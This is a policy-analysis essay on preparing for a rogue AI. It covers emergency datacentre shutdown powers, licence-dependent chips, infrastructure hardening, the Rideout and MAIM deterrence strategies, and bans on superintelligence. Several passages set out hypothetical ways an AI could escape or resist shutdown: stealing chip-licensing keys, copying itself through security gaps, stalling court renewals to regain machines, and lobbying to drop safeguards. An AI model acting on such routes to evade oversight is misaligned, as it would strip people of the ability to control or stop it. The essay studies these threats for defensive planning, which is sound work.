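A government could prepare to switch off the datacentres an AI runs on by creating legal powers, installing equipment at the sites or changing the chips. Some legal powers already exist. A 1942 amendment to the US Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about how far this covers the internet, and an AI's escape from an American company may not count as a war or the threat of one. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but that power is better suited to products that break the rules than to emergencies. Neither law clearly gives anyone standing authority to switch off a particular datacentre immediately.

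A breaker inside the datacentre would do well on most of the tests. It works without a network, one or two people can use it, and stopping a single site causes little enough disruption to be justified on weak evidence. It has to be inside because large datacentres have their own generators, which start when the grid fails. An inspector can easily see whether someone has removed it, but the only way to find out whether it works is a real shutdown, which companies dislike.

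Other proposals would build control into the chips. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, notes that engineers could update chips to report their location, but had not done so when he wrote. Knowing a chip's location would help people find a hidden site but would not shut it down. A more ambitious proposal is to make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. If each licence lasted a week, people could halt every such chip within a week by issuing no more licences. Unlike an ordinary switch, which requires people to reach the AI, this would work even if the AI had cut their communications.

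Licensed chips remain a proposal. An AI might steal the key that signs the licences or find a flaw in the chip, and other countries might build chips without the mechanism. Even if the rule applied everywhere, it would take years to matter. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and nobody retires old chips. Three years after the rule began, seven-eighths of all computing power would be on chips that need a licence. An AI could still run on the other eighth, which would equal all the computing power the world had when the rule began.

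### Hardening

Hardening makes power, water, hospitals and communications harder to break and quicker to repair, and nobody has to decide when to use it. Examples include spare transformers, water valves that people can turn by hand, and hospital staff who can still work on paper. Smith and colleagues report that participants in Robot Insurgency named hardening as one of three priorities, along with a detailed response plan and the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly.

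Much of the preparation already exists in some form. Hospitals have generators, and many organisations keep offline copies of their records. But they mostly prepared for storms, equipment failures and human criminals. A generator with three days of fuel is very useful after a storm, but much less useful if an AI can keep the grid down for months.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that hardening would be worthwhile even if no AI ever turned on people. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complicated system combine in unforeseen ways and spread because the parts depend closely on each other and there is too little slack. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, so a country that handled them well could overtake one that got advanced AI first. Suppose one country gains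 100 a year from AI but loses 50 to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains the same and loses only 20. The second country's total would overtake the first's about five years and four months after the first country started.

This argument also bears on whether hardening would last, because an AI would have more trouble persuading a government to drop a measure that saved money every year than one that had sat unused for a decade. But Jackson's examples are mostly accidents well short of a national catastrophe, so they are weaker evidence about a deliberate attack.

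### The AGI Rideout strategy

In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to rivalry between states. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do many important tasks at least as well as people. Frelinger and Mueller worry that countries will take reckless risks if they believe that the first to get AGI will dominate the rest. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to attack and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. The idea comes from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack made such an attack less tempting.

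Rideout is still a proposal. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's critique, it would involve a new Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The blogger points out that new agencies often slow decisions down. He also sees a contradiction, because the paper questions whether states can tell when a rival is close to AGI but relies on the intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. This objection seems answerable, since a new kind of drone swarm is probably easier to notice than an improvement to a model inside a laboratory. His more serious objection is that a self-improving AI could get so far ahead that riding out the transition would only postpone defeat.

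Rideout is meant for a contest with other states, and parts of it could backfire against a rogue AI. If the American AI industry spread out its datacentres, protected them and gave them backup power, China would find them harder to sabotage, but the American government would also find them harder to shut down if an AI took them over. To guard against a rogue AI, it would be safer to spend the money on hospitals and water systems than on the machines an AI would need.

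### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that AI projects should stay vulnerable to sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They think rivals would have reason to act whether the project succeeded or its developers lost control of it. If the threat worked, no project would get far enough ahead to open a large capability gap, and people would have more time to learn how to control superintelligent systems.

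Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China will delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage (about 60 per cent).
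- If China does that, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The sabotage could include cyberattacks on training runs, cable cutting, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and even nuclear weapons. States already have many of these tools, but no government appears to have adopted MAIM as a policy.

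Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns how much rivals would know about each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find this progress harder to observe than MAIM assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that deterrence needs a clear red line and a believable threat, and concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. A nuclear launch is a single event, but as Delaney points out, a country could increase its computing power gradually and never take a step large enough to justify an attack.

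Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other obsessively, could easily misread what it saw, and would be most tempted to strike first when the evidence was least clear.

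thezvi thinks a successful attack might gain only a few months. He also expects human saboteurs to achieve less as AIs take over more of the work and check it for errors. If he is right, the threat would be weakest just when a project was becoming most dangerous.

Defenders of MAIM can answer some of this. Delaney notes that vague threats can deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is probably more careful than it would be if it knew that nobody would shoot. A rival could also use a cyberattack to show how serious it was before doing anything worse. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats more stable. This is their strongest point, because even people who dislike the arrangement can accept it.

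As a preparation against a rogue AI, MAIM does well on one of the four tests, since a single government can act without asking others. It does badly on another, acting on weak evidence, because attacking a nuclear power by mistake could do enormous harm. MAIM also depends on rivals being able to see what AI companies are doing and sabotage it, so Delaney suggests that its supporters might want those companies to stop short of the highest level of security. The same security gaps might help an AI copy itself to outside computers.

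### The costs of acting early

On 13 January 2018, a state employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent an alert telling people that a ballistic missile was on its way. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. An alarm that goes off on weak evidence will often be wrong, even when using it is worthwhile. In the datacentre example, if one alert in a hundred is real, shutting down every time costs almost $5 billion in false alarms for each $10 billion loss it prevents. This is worthwhile for society, but unless somebody compensated the company that owns the datacentre, it would have a strong incentive to raise the threshold or disconnect the alarm.

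A government with the power to shut down datacentres might also use it against a newspaper or company that had annoyed it. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government cut almost the whole country off the internet for about five days. To limit such misuse, a shutdown order could expire after three days unless a court renewed it, but an AI might then get its machines back just by delaying the court. Keeping the machines off until several people agreed to restart them would protect better against an AI, but it would also make the power more dangerous in the hands of a bad government.

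Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year later would mean about six million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk of everyone dying by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many lives. Many people who worry about AI would expect a delay to reduce the risk by more than that, while many who don't would expect a much smaller reduction. But most hardening and emergency planning need not delay AI, so this objection applies mainly to proposals that would slow or stop its development.

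### Resilience or switches

Mazarr thinks people searching for a decisive measure misunderstand the danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so there will be no single moment when one side can dominate everyone. Instead, he expects a growing series of separate dangers, such as an engineered disease or an attack on the power grid. His alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack rivals' AI projects, better intelligence about AI, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. At its centre is a large programme to help society withstand attacks.

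Resilience has practical advantages over a switch. It works even if nobody recognises an emergency, and it is spread over thousands of hospitals, waterworks and town halls, so an AI could hardly remove all of it unnoticed. But resilience does not stop an AI from growing. If an AI doubled its machines every month, a country that kept its water running for a year would face about 4,000 times as many machines at the end of the year as at the start. A switch that worked in the first week would have helped far more.

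Mazarr's case therefore depends on AI improving gradually, as he expects. If it does, people can repair the damage from each incident and learn from it. If one system improves quickly, people would need an off switch they could use while the system still runs on machines they can find, and resilience would mostly help them hold out long enough to use it.

### Not building such systems

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no preparation for fighting a superintelligence is good enough, and that the only safe course is an international agreement not to build one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a related conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the reasons people give for racing to build superintelligence. If it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also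 be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, they would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race but would race if it expected the others to. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If the other side will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds, so inspections would be enough if they made each side fairly confident that the other was holding back. But if racing alone were worth 5, a state would do better to race however much it trusted the other. The argument therefore depends on convincing leaders that winning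 the race would be bad for them, and a leader who expected to control the AI might not agree.

They also think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. That looks doubtful now, because the companies building the most capable systems also sell them to the public.

A ban is also a preparation that has to last. One large advantage it has over the others is that its enforcers would be looking for human cheats about as clever as themselves. But their work would get harder as methods improved. If the computing needed to build a dangerous system halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, few enough to fit in a basement.
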